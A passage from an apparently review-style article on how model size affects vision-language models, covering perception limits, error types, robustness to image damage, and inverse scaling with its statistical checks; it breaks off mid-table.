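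On TextVQA, the 0.6B model got 71.3% when it answered by itself but only 50.7% when it wrote descriptions for a 4B reasoning module, so it must have been able to use text in the images that it left out of its descriptions. On OCR-VQA, which asks about book covers, it got 41.1% by itself and 71.8% with the reasoning module, so its descriptions contained information that it could not turn into a correct choice itself. The loss attributed to perception therefore includes some failure to describe what the model saw, and a small model's wrong answer about a book cover does not prove that it misread the cover.

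The experiment also leaves out grounding, because locating an object involves no separate reasoning step. So it doesn't directly explain the 48% loss on grounding, the largest in the study.

### Why perception might depend on the backbone

All four models receive essentially the same visual information, but a smaller backbone gets less out of it. Endo and Yeung-Levy hypothesize that this is because a small backbone has room for fewer visual skills. In their view, training on varied visual tasks requires a model to learn many separate skills, such as finding a named object, reading a title or comparing two textures. They draw on the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory that abilities come in discrete units and that a model can learn only a limited number of them.

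The ImageNet result fits this account, since naming the main object is a single skill that the models were trained on heavily. The account also fits the finding that extra training on image descriptions reduces the performance lost by using a smaller perception module. That finding led the researchers to a remedy called Extract+Think, discussed in a later section. But the extra training would also help a model that perceived images accurately and described them poorly, so the finding doesn't show which explanation is correct. A more direct test would keep the model small and vary the number of visual tasks in its training.

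Whatever the cause of this result, the backbone term in the previous section's Separable Law is not purely a reasoning term, because a larger backbone also extracts more from the same visual tokens. Zhao and colleagues found a fitted error floor close to zero in 72% of their fits for perception questions and 53% of their fits for reasoning questions. This is consistent with larger backbones and more visual tokens together fixing many perceptual errors.

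However, larger models do not do better on every perceptual task. Saxena and colleagues studied 19 models and found that larger ones sometimes did worse than smaller ones. When the models reasoned step by step, the cases where this still happened were mainly on perception benchmarks (see the next section). The largest backbone Endo and Yeung-Levy tested had 8 billion parameters, so their results only show what a model loses below that size.

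### Different errors or only more of them?

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) examines whether small models make different kinds of mistakes from larger ones, or the same kinds more often. It compares two models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. The larger is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to store most parameters in 4 bits, and the smaller is SmolVLM2-500M, which has half a billion parameters stored in the usual 16 bits.

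Both models answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2 and captioned 2,000 photographs from the COCO collection. On VQAv2, the 7B model got 55.6% right and the 500M model 47.8%. On COCO, they scored 91.0% and 92.2% respectively, but a caption counted as correct if it shared one content word with the reference caption. Erol acknowledges that the similar COCO scores don't show that the captions were equally good.

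Erol then took 100 errors by each model on each dataset and had GPT-4o sort them into five categories. The published results give the first three categories as percentages of their combined total. Converted back into counts, they are:

| Type of error | VQAv2, 500M | VQAv2, 7B | COCO, 500M | COCO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness: misses a prominent object | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Semantic drift: right object, wrong detail | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
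| Prior bias: plausible for such a scene, wrong for this image | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial or counting error | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

These are shares of each model's errors, and the 500M model made more errors on VQAv2. Multiplying the shares by the error rates gives a rough estimate of how often each mistake occurs. The 500M model gets a detail wrong, such as a colour or an action, on about 26 of every 100 questions, and the 7B model on about 12. Spatial and counting errors are about equally common in the two models, at 10 and 11 per 100. Errors from prior bias rise from about 2 per 100 in the 500M model to 5 in the 7B model. The larger model's advantage on this test therefore comes mostly from getting details right.

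The increase in prior bias might mean that a larger backbone relies more on what such a scene usually contains, but it rests on only 11 answers against 3. GPT-4o also judged the errors without seeing the images. It had only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, so it could not reliably tell whether a model had overlooked an object or guessed from the setting.

The scoring also penalised caution. When asked whether some boats were seaworthy, the 7B model answered that the image alone was not enough to tell. This counted as an error because the reference answer was "yes".

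Erol found a clearer difference when he asked both models about images they had already described correctly. He asked whether it was true that the image did *not* show what the model had described, so the right answer was "no". The 500M model wrongly said "yes" for all 100 COCO images, and the 7B model did so for 14. This result could come from a failure to understand negation or from a tendency to say "yes" to any question of this form. When given an open-ended request to name something absent from a VQAv2 image, the 500M model succeeded 99% of the time and the 7B model 56%.

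Erol's comparison can't show that size caused any of these differences, because the models also differ in numerical precision, vision encoder, language backbone and training. Compression to 4 bits could itself have changed the 7B model's errors, and so could Qwen's training data. Erol states this limitation and applies the findings only to this pair of models. Isolating the effect of size would require the same error analysis on several models from one family at the same precision. Endo and Yeung-Levy trained models this way to compare overall performance.

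### Accuracy on damaged images

Benchmarks mostly use clean images, while users upload blurred, dark or badly resized ones. If larger backbones extract more information from the same visual tokens, they might also handle these images better.

Erol tested this with moderate blur on 100 images that both models had answered correctly, and each model then got 97 right. Erol also tested two more models at 16 bits to separate the effect of precision from that of size. The 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97 both before and after blurring, while the 3B version fell from 81 to 77. Erol takes the 7B result as a sign that 4-bit compression makes a model more sensitive to blur. That inference is weak, because the 4-bit model started at 100 only as a result of choosing images it had answered correctly, and the 4-bit and 16-bit versions both scored 97 after blurring. The differences are also only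 three or four images.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is a much broader test that alters images in 49 ways, including noise, fog, compression, rotation and added text. It applies 42 of these at three strengths and the other seven, such as flipping the image, in a single form, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine models, eight of which belong to families with more than one size. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a harder test of university subjects.

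The next table gives accuracy on clean images and average accuracy over the 133 settings. The averages are calculated from Saxena and colleagues' results.

| Model | MMBench, clean | MMBench, altered | MMMU-Pro, clean | MMMU-Pro, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 86.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 87.7 | 35.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 90.7 | 89.0 | 40.7 | 38.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 82.8 | 37.3 | 35.9 |
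| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 85.8 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 83.9 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 86.1 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 86.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 |

A model that does better on clean images generally does better on altered ones too. On both tests, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scores higher on altered images than the 4B model does on clean ones. But larger models don't always do better. On MMBench, InternVL3.5-14B scores lower than the 8B model on both clean and altered images.

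Model size has little effect on how much accuracy is lost. On MMBench, the largest model in each family loses slightly less than the smallest, but the difference is always under one point. Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness does not follow parameter count.

On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen models lose more accuracy than the smaller ones when images are damaged. This does not mean they handle damaged images worse, because they gain more from clean images to begin with. The 4B and 30B-A3B models both score about 24% without any image, but a clean image adds 7 points for the 4B model and 17 for the 30B-A3B. A small drop in accuracy can therefore mean that a model was making little use of the image.

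Larger models are not reliably more robust to the most damaging image alterations. The worst on MMBench was strong upsampling, which enlarges an image by interpolating between its pixels. It lowered the scores of the three Qwen models by 26, 30 and 29 points, in order of size, and those of the three InternVL models by 31, 32 and 29. Changes that look mild to a person can also do more harm than obvious ones. A slight glass blur, which distorts fine local structure, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6.

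Saxena and colleagues suspect that such distortions disrupt the small patches that the vision encoder processes. They did not test this, but it would explain why a larger backbone helps so little, since the InternVL models in the table all have the same 0.3-billion-parameter encoder. Model family can matter more than size here. Strong shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in poor light, lowered MMBench scores by an average of 12.4 points for the InternVL models and 5.1 for the Qwen models.

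## On which questions do larger models err more than smaller ones?

On the MMBench sample in the previous section, InternVL3.5-14B made more mistakes than the 8B model even on clean images. Researchers call it inverse scaling when a larger model does worse than a smaller one of the same family on some kind of task. They first studied it in text-only models.

### Inverse scaling in text-only models

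The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report that it drew 99 entries, 11 of which won prizes. The organisers ran the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Contestants could not access some of these models, so they could not tailor a task to the quirks of every series. The winning tasks are mostly easy for people, and hired annotators agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the questions they checked.

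McKenzie and colleagues propose four reasons why a larger model might do worse:

- It relies too heavily on memorised text. One task asks for a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy", and larger models more often choose "fonder" anyway.
- It performs an easier task that resembles the real one. When a question asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, larger models tend to answer "dog".
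- It imitates human mistakes in its training text. If having a pet means that John has a dog, and John has no dog, then he has no pet. Many larger models reject this valid argument, as people often do.
- It picks up a misleading pattern from worked examples. In one task, every example bet with good odds wins and every bet with bad odds loses. Larger models then judge the final bet by its result and ignore its odds.

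Some of these trends reversed in still larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the PaLM models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on those four.

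McKenzie and colleagues point out that the recovery was incomplete on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including the beagle task and the "heavy" task, where the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. They also found the opposite pattern on a task that involved copying out sentences. Larger models at first got better at it, but then began to obey commands hidden in the sentences. A trend measured on small models therefore may not predict whether larger ones will do better or worse.

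Wei and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a U-shaped curve appears when a model learns the easier task before the real one. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) applies a similar idea to negated questions, treating performance on them as a combination of two abilities: answering the plain question and understanding the negation. A simple model shows how the two can produce a U. Let *q* be the share of plain two-choice questions that a model answers correctly, and *h* the share of negated questions on which it takes account of the "not". When it overlooks the "not", it gives its answer to the plain question, which is right only if that answer would have been wrong originally. So

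accuracy on negated questions = *hq* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*).

Here are three invented models:

| Model | Plain questions right (*q*) | "Not" taken into account (*h*) | Negated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Medium | 90% | 20% | 26% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 86% |

On some questions, a medium-sized model makes more mistakes than a small one because it knows far more. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from a test of academic knowledge. The question asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models assigned high confidence to the answer that would be right without "doesn't" and the lowest confidence to the correct one.

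### Negated questions about images

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, looked for the same curve in 20 VLMs from seven families. They had GPT-4o negate multiple-choice questions from 20 existing datasets, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?". For each question, they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer, and swapped which counted as correct. This produced 7,379 two-choice questions, on which random guessing scores 50%. In a manual check of 100, 97 were properly negated.

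Every model did much worse on the negated questions, by 29.7 points on average. The best on the plain questions, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people answered 89% of a sample of 100 negated questions correctly. These are the scores for three families with at least three sizes:

| Model | Plain questions | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-8B | 83.8 | 55.7 |
| Cambrian-13B | 83.6 | 50.3 |
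| Cambrian-34B | 87.4 | 59.9 |
| VILA1.5-3B | 76.1 | 44.8 |
| VILA1.5-8B | 78.5 | 56.2 |
| VILA1.5-13B | 79.6 | 51.2 |
| VILA1.5-40B | 85.7 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 85.4 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2 | 72.7 |

Zhang and colleagues see a U-shaped trend in accuracy on negated questions, though they also call it only a "hint". Only Cambrian clearly shows it. VILA's accuracy rises, dips and rises again. LLaVA-1.5 drops from 47.9% at 7B to 40.3% at 13B, but has no larger size that could show a recovery. In the other four families, larger models made fewer errors. The dips are too large to be sampling error, which is about one point either way on this test, but they all occur at 13B.

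Zhang and colleagues give the explanation illustrated by the table of invented models, that models improve at plain questions before they improve at negation. Their scores don't support this well. Between 8B and 13B, Cambrian's accuracy on plain questions did not improve, and VILA's rose by only 1.1 points while its accuracy on negated questions fell by 5.0. By the formula above, the share of questions on which the models took account of the "not" must have fallen, from about 58% to 50% in Cambrian and from 61% to 52% in VILA.

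The formula does help explain why most families only improve. Even Molmo-1B, with one billion parameters, got 80.7% of plain questions right and 32.2% of negated ones, far below chance. It was already at the bottom of the U-shaped curve, so larger models could hardly do worse. Scores may be poor overall because training data contains few negations. Only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not".

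### Comparing two models question by question

Researchers designed the contest tasks and NegVQA to be difficult in a particular way. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena et al.) looked for inverse scaling in eight ordinary benchmarks that developers use to advertise their models. It tested 19 models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 families on 29,386 questions each. The models had to answer directly, without first reasoning step by step.

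Each benchmark sorts its questions into kinds, such as jigsaw puzzles or organic chemistry. For every kind, the researchers compared every pair of sizes within a family and counted the flips in each direction:

- FlipInv is the number of questions that the smaller model gets right and the larger one gets wrong.
- FlipNorm is the number that the larger model gets right and the smaller one gets wrong.
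- Net is FlipInv minus FlipNorm, so a positive Net means that the smaller model did better.

Their strongest case comes from the Jigsaw questions in BLINK, a benchmark of visual tasks that people can solve at a glance. Each question shows a picture with its lower right corner missing and two candidate pieces, and asks which piece fits. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answered the same 150 questions:

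| | 30B-A3B right | 30B-A3B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **4B right** | 81 | 45 |
| **4B wrong** | 9 | 15 |

Only the 4B model was right on 45 of the 150 puzzles (FlipInv), and only the 30B-A3B model was right on 9 (FlipNorm). The Net of 36 is a difference in accuracy of 24 percentage points (84% against 60%). The difference in ability is probably greater, because a random guess is right half the time. By the guessing formula in the first section, the 4B model could solve 68% of the puzzles without guessing, and the 30B-A3B only 20%. The 30B-A3B has fewer active parameters than the 4B, but the dense 32B model was also less accurate than the 4B. Only the 4B was right on 44 questions, and only the 32B was right on 11.

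Saxena and colleagues count a comparison as inverse scaling if it covers at least 20 questions and Net is 5 or more. This threshold is low for categories with many questions. A Net of 5 is a gap of 25 percentage points on 20 questions, but less than half a percentage point on the 1,109 questions in MMBench's largest category.

Some of the 183 reported cases with a Net between 5 and 7 might disappear if the test were repeated. When the researchers reran six of the strongest cases on different hardware, with the same questions in the same order, Net changed by up to 11, from 36 to 25 in the Jigsaw case. The smaller model still did better in all six, including when the researchers changed the order of the answer options.

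Most of the flips appear to be real mistakes by the larger model. GPT-5.4 reviewed 1,300 of them and attributed only 2.6% to bad or ambiguous questions. Three of the researchers checked 127 by hand and attributed 15.7% to such questions. That figure is probably too high for flips in general, because the researchers deliberately oversampled questions that an AI judge had flagged as defective.

### How often the smaller model does better

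Saxena and colleagues found that the smaller model led by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model led by at least that much in 5,000 comparisons, about 13 times as many, and was ahead by any margin in 74.8%. Only 16 of the 375 cases remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

The rate varies widely between benchmarks:

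| Benchmark | Cases | Comparisons | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (visual tasks, often with several images) | 95 | 658 | 14.4% |
| MMT-Bench (wide mix of visual tasks) | 87 | 1,504 | 5.8% |
| MME (yes/no questions on perception and reasoning) | 35 | 658 | 5.3% |
| MMBench (general perception and reasoning) | 14 | 282 | 5.0% |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 115 | 5,076 | 2.3% |
| AI2D (school science diagrams) | 9 | 611 | 1.5% |
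| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 3 | 235 | 1.3% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 17 | 1,410 | 1.2% |

MMMU has the most cases but also by far the most comparisons, because it divides its questions into so many subjects. Many of these have fewer than 100 questions, so a Net of 5 is harder to reach there than on BLINK, where each kind has between 117 and 172. That probably explains part of the difference between the two benchmarks' rates. The number of questions doesn't explain why BLINK's rate is so much higher than AI2D's, since one kind of AI2D question has 1,162 examples.

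The rates are similar for InternVL3.5 (3.3%), Qwen3-VL (3.7%) and Gemma 3 (3.9%). Molmo 2's rate is 9.0%, but it comes from a single pair of models, 4B and 8B. On BLINK, Molmo 2's smaller model answers at least five more questions correctly than the larger one in 8 of the 14 kinds of question.

Most of these reversals are not visible in a benchmark's overall score, where the largest model in each family usually scores highest or close to it. The exceptions are mainly on BLINK, where Molmo 2 scores 63.5% at 4B and 59.3% at 8B, and Qwen3-VL scores 66.4% at 4B and 62.4% at 30B-A3B.

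Developers' own results contain reversals too. Saxena and colleagues point out three in the scores that Alibaba published for Qwen3-VL:

- On BLINK, the 8B model scored 69.1, above both the 30B-A3B (67.7) and the 32B (67.3).
- On VLMs Are Blind, a test of simple visual perception, the 32B model scored 87.0 and the 235B-A22B only 80.4.
- On CountBench, a counting test, scores fell from 88.4 at 2B to 84.9 at 4B and 80.5 at 8B.

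The CountBench decline does not continue at 32B, where Alibaba reports a score of 94.9. Among the versions of the three small models that Alibaba trained to reason before answering, scores rise with size, from 84.1 to 91.5. The BLINK reversal also disappeared when Saxena and colleagues tested the same models, with the 32B scoring slightly higher than the 8B (66.7% against 65.9%).

### The tasks that recur

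If inverse scaling were only a quirk of individual models, it would affect different questions in different families. Thirteen kinds of question showed it in at least three of the four families:

| Benchmark | Kind of question | Families | Cases | Largest Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | Multi-view reasoning | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| BLINK | Jigsaw | 3 | 16 | 36 |
| BLINK | Forensic detection | 3 | 13 | 30 |
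| BLINK | Relative reflectance | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| BLINK | Object localization | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| MME | Scene | 3 | 21 | 16 |
| MMT-Bench | Autonomous driving | 3 | 9 | 23 |
| MMT-Bench | Relation reasoning | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| MMT-Bench | Emotion | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| MMBench | Coarse perception | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| MMMU | Organic chemistry | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| MMMU | Investment | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| MMMU | Thermodynamics | 3 | 3 | 9 |

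These 13 kinds of question account for about a third of all the cases. The researchers compared 222 kinds in each family. If each family's reversals had been spread among them at random, only about four kinds would have recurred in three families. Some of the excess may arise because kinds with many questions reach a Net of 5 more easily in any family. Still, 13 is enough to suggest that something about the tasks themselves contributes to the reversals.

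The recurrence is much weaker under a stricter threshold. With a minimum Net of 10, only multi-view reasoning, Jigsaw, scene and coarse perception still recur in three families. With a minimum of 15, only multi-view reasoning and Jigsaw do.

Multi-view reasoning is the only kind of question that recurs in all four model families. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) describes it as a test of whether a model can work out how a camera moved between two viewpoints. The model sees one frame from the beginning of a video and one from the end, and must say whether the camera is moving left or right. In one example, the frames show a light blue thermos in slightly different positions. Qwen3-VL-2B correctly answers "right" and the 32B model answers "left", though both models describe where the thermos is.

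In the rerun, the 2B and 8B models each got 51.9% of these questions right, and the 32B model got 24.1%. With two options, 51.9% is about chance, so the small models did not have a skill that the large one lacked. A model that saw nothing useful would also be right about half the time, so the 32B model must be picking up something about the motion and drawing the opposite conclusion. This resembles the beagle question, where a model has to know that a beagle is a dog before it can be misled, but nobody has shown that the two failures have the same cause.

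In the forensic detection task, the model has to pick which of four images is most likely to be a real photograph. InternVL3.5-2B did better than the 30B-A3B model on 30 of 132 questions and worse on none. But in the rerun, the smaller model scored 23.5%, about what guessing among four options would give, and the larger one scored 2.3%. Here too, the smaller model does better because it is guessing while the larger one is consistently wrong.

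Eight of the ten strongest cases of a larger model erring more than a smaller one come from BLINK. In five of those eight, the smaller model is close to chance. The other three are Jigsaw cases, two from Qwen3-VL and one from Molmo 2, where the smaller model gets about 80% right and the larger one about 60%. Of these eight cases, only the Jigsaw ones are cases where a user would lose a useful ability by switching to the larger model, because neither model is fit for the task in the other five.

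All five smaller Qwen3-VL models beat the largest, the 235B-A22B, on MMT-Bench's autonomous driving questions, by between 14 and 23 points. In one question about traffic lights, the 2B model correctly answers that the lights are red, but the 235B-A22B answers "yellow". The next largest model, the 32B, was right on 17 questions that the 235B-A22B got wrong, and the reverse was true of only one question.

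The reversals on university subjects are smaller and less stable. A typical investment question is to find the expected return on a share that costs $35 now and is expected to cost $45 in a year, with no dividend. Gemma 3 4B picks the correct answer, 28.57%, but the 12B model picks 27.39%. When Saxena and colleagues prompted both models in each pair to reason step by step, few of the reversals on MMMU remained, compared with over two-fifths of those on BLINK.

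### Dips instead of steady decline

Few kinds of question become steadily harder as models grow. The 375 cases come from 171 combinations of a model family and a kind of question, and in 87% of those combinations, accuracy both rises and falls as size increases. Of the roughly 22 exceptions, 20 come from Molmo 2, whose accuracy cannot change direction because it has only two sizes. Another is Gemma 3 on ScienceQA questions about basic economic principles, where the 12B model scores 15.5 points below the 4B, and the 27B scores 23.9 points below the 12B.

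Qwen3-VL's Jigsaw scores are more typical:

| Model | 2B | 4B | 8B | 30B-A3B | 32B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw accuracy | 64.7 | 84.0 | 71.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 70.7 |

The 4B model stands out more than the larger ones do. The 235B-A22B is six points better than the 2B, so someone who tested only those two sizes would conclude that scale helps. The result therefore depends heavily on which sizes a study compares. Of the 375 cases, 197 involve neighbouring sizes in a family.

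Some of the ups and downs are noise. Saxena and colleagues illustrate them with InternVL3.5 on mechanics of materials, an engineering subject in MMMU. Accuracy rises from 27.6% at 1B to 62.1% at 38B, with a dip on the way, then falls back to 27.6% in the 241B-A28B model. But the set has only 29 questions, so each is worth 3.4 points. On MMMU's larger test set, which has 364 questions on the same subject, no pair of InternVL models met the threshold for inverse scaling.

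Reversals become rarer as the difference in size grows. The rate falls only slightly, to 3.3%, when the larger model has at least twice the total parameters of the smaller one. But when Saxena and colleagues compared just the smallest and largest models in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, the smaller one led by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons, or 1.4%. Five of the nine came from Gemma 3, whose largest model has less than seven times as many parameters as its smallest, and none came from InternVL3.5, where the ratio is over 200.

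The other four came from Qwen3-VL, where the 2B model beat the 235B-A22B on autonomous driving, visual illusions, scene recognition and multi-view reasoning. The difference was 11 questions out of 400 on scene recognition and 19 out of 100 on autonomous driving.

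## Is size the cause when a larger model does worse?

The 375 cases of inverse scaling in the previous section come from released models, which can differ in design and training as well as in size. A smaller model can also score higher by luck, because some answer keys are wrong, or because the prompt suits it better. Saxena and colleagues checked several of these explanations, and studies of text-only and video models provide evidence on others.

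### Luck on the questions

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether two models that answered the same questions differ by more than luck. It uses only the flips, which are the questions that exactly one model got right, because the other questions favour neither model. If the models are equally good, each flip is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would favour the smaller model at least as strongly as the observed flips do.

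Suppose two equally good models have 40 flips between them. The smaller one would win at least 23 by luck 21% of the time, giving it the lead of five or more that Saxena and colleagues report as inverse scaling. To get a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, it would have to win at least 26, a lead of 12. A lead of five is stronger evidence when there are fewer flips, because the smaller model would win five out of five by luck only 3% of the time. In the strongest Jigsaw case, the smaller model won 45 flips and lost 9, which would happen by luck less than once in two million tries.

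The p-values for all 375 cases depend heavily on the size of the lead:

| Smaller model's lead | Cases | p below 0.05 | Significant after correcting for 375 tests | Significant after correcting for 10,434 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 183 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–10 | 76 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| 11–15 | 68 | 49 | 16 | 0 |
| 16–20 | 32 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| 21 or more | 16 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| All | 375 | 133 | 54 | 16 |

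Saxena and colleagues made 10,434 comparisons, and in 133 of them the smaller model did better with a p-value below 0.05, before any correction. If size never made a difference, that threshold could produce up to about 520 false alarms, so the count alone is not evidence of inverse scaling. The 133 cases may not all be luck, though, because larger models are usually better, which makes lucky wins by smaller ones rarer.

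The last two columns use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires smaller p-values as the number of tests grows. It aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. The researchers had already selected the 375 cases because the smaller model did better in them, so correcting for only 375 tests is too lenient. Correcting for all 10,434 comparisons leaves 16 of these cases significant, each with a p-value below about 1 in 13,000. The same correction leaves 2,478 comparisons in which the larger model does significantly better.

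The 16 cases also overlap, because one model that is bad at one task can account for several of them. Judging by the published flip counts, they come from only nine combinations of a model family and a kind of question. In four of the cases, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B does worse than four different smaller models on forensic detection. In another three, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B does worse than three different smaller models on autonomous driving.

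However, a reversal that fails the correction may still be real, because many kinds of question have too few examples to tell. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb for the standard error of the gap between two models that answer the same *n* questions:

standard error ≈ √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the accuracy of either model. With 150 questions and an accuracy of 70%, this is 3.7 percentage points, so the test would often miss a real gap of five points.

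InternVL3.5-38B's lead over the 241B-A28B model in mechanics of materials had a p-value of about 0.001, which is too large to remain significant after the full correction. The lead disappeared on a larger set of questions, so in this case more data supported the stricter standard.

### Luck in training

McNemar's test can show that Qwen3-VL-4B is better at Jigsaw than the 32B model, but it cannot show that other models trained at those sizes would differ in the same way. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Developers usually release one model of each size, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of those choices.

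Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, measured this luck in BERT, an early text-only language model. They pretrained models of five sizes with ten random seeds each, then fine-tuned each model five times for each test, giving 50 fine-tuned models per size.

On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, one model of the largest size did worse than one of the next largest size on 4.5% of questions and better on 7%. But two models of the same size that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different answers on about 8% of questions, and their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. Comparing one model of each size question by question therefore shows little about the effect of size.

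To remove this noise, Zhong and colleagues averaged each question's accuracy over many models. They estimated how many apparent declines were false alarms by comparing two groups that each contained half large and half small models. After this correction, the largest size still did worse than the smallest on at least 4% of MNLI questions, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Across three tests, the lower bound was between 1% and 4%. This is good evidence that a larger model can really do worse on some questions, though these models were tiny by current standards and handled only text.

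Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on VLMs, but two smaller ones show why it matters:

- *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a contest entry that fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four amounts of data. With one training run per amount, errors seemed to fall steadily as the data grew, by 14 test items in total. When the researchers repeated the training with three new seeds, the averages differed by only one item.
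- *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM with three seeds and found that its overall BLINK accuracy had a standard deviation of about half a point. The true variation is probably larger, because all three runs saw the data in the same order.

Half a point is small compared with the 4.2 points by which Molmo 2's 4B model beats the 8B on BLINK. The random seed is therefore unlikely to explain that gap, although scores on a single kind of question should vary more than the overall score.

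### Architecture and vision encoders

A mixture-of-experts model can count as "larger" than a dense one while using fewer parameters per token. The last column of the next table gives the number of kinds of question that still show inverse scaling in at least three of the four families after certain comparisons are left out.

| Comparisons included | Number | Cases | Rate | Recurring kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
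| All | 10,434 | 375 | 3.6% | 13 |
| Larger model has at least twice the active parameters | 8,214 | 239 | 2.9% | 11 |
| Dense models only | 5,550 | 193 | 3.5% | 8 |
| Same type of vision encoder | 5,994 | 271 | 4.5% | 10 |

The reversal rate is almost the same without mixture-of-experts models, so they are not the main cause. Seven of the 16 cases that remain after the strict correction are between two dense models. But the definition of "larger" matters. The reversal rate is 6.1% in the comparisons that the active-parameter rule removes, about twice the rate in the rest.

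A change of vision encoder cannot explain most cases either. All the Gemma 3 models share one frozen encoder, and both Molmo 2 models use the same encoder design, yet these two families account for 46 cases. Reversals occur in only 2.3% of pairs where the encoder type differs, but this is not clear evidence that a better encoder prevents them, because these pairs also tend to be further apart in size, which makes reversals rarer.

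None of these restrictions controls for training. A developer may train different sizes on different data, or put more effort into fine-tuning one of them, and outsiders often cannot check.

### Bad questions, answer order and contamination

If a question has a wrong answer key, a better model may lose a point for giving the right answer. In the hand check of 127 flips described earlier, at least two of the three human raters judged 84.3% to be genuine errors by the larger model. Two AI judges found a higher share of genuine errors in the full sample of 1,300 flips. GPT-5.4 attributed 2.6% of the flips to bad or ambiguous questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 10.5%. The questions the human raters rejected came mostly from MME and from tests of specialist knowledge. On BLINK, where most of the strongest reversals occur, the human raters and AI judges agreed that almost all the flips were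 genuine errors.

"Genuine error" only means that the larger model answered a fair question wrongly. It may have guessed wrong while the smaller model guessed right. The raters also saw only flips that favoured the smaller model, so the check cannot show whether bad questions favour smaller models more often than larger ones.

In their study of BERT, Zhong and colleagues tested whether bad answer keys explained why larger models did worse on some MNLI questions. One of the researchers checked questions that the smallest models almost always got right and the largest almost always got wrong, mixed with ordinary questions and without knowing which were which. The answer key was clearly correct for 66% of the first group and 86% of the ordinary questions. Bad keys therefore exaggerated the larger models' apparent losses, but the losses remained after the researchers adjusted for those keys.

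The order of the answer options can also matter if one model tends to favour, say, the first option. The smaller model stayed ahead when Saxena and colleagues reordered the options in six of their strongest cases, but the size of its lead was less stable. Swapping the two options in Jigsaw raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B from 60.7% to 70.0% and lowered that of the 4B model from 80.7% to 76.0%, which cut the smaller model's lead from 30 questions to 9. On forensic detection, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B scored no higher than 8% in any order, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so a preference for one letter is unlikely to explain that failure. The researchers did not reorder the options in the other 369 cases or test reworded questions.

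They also could not check for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen benchmark questions during training. Contamination could create a reversal if the smaller model had seen more of the questions, or had seen them more recently in training, but it would hide reversals if larger models had memorised more correct answers. Testing the same models on newly written questions would help to settle whether contamination caused the reversals.

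### Step-by-step reasoning

Saxena and colleagues told the models to reply with only the answer, which might lower the score of a larger model that reasons well when allowed to. They therefore retested both models in all 375 cases, this time telling them to think step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from 8 questions to 0.

In 96 cases the smaller model still led by at least five, and in 101 the larger model now led by that much. The results vary widely between benchmarks:

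| Benchmark | Cases | Smaller still leads by 5 or more | Neither leads by 5 | Larger now leads by 5 or more |
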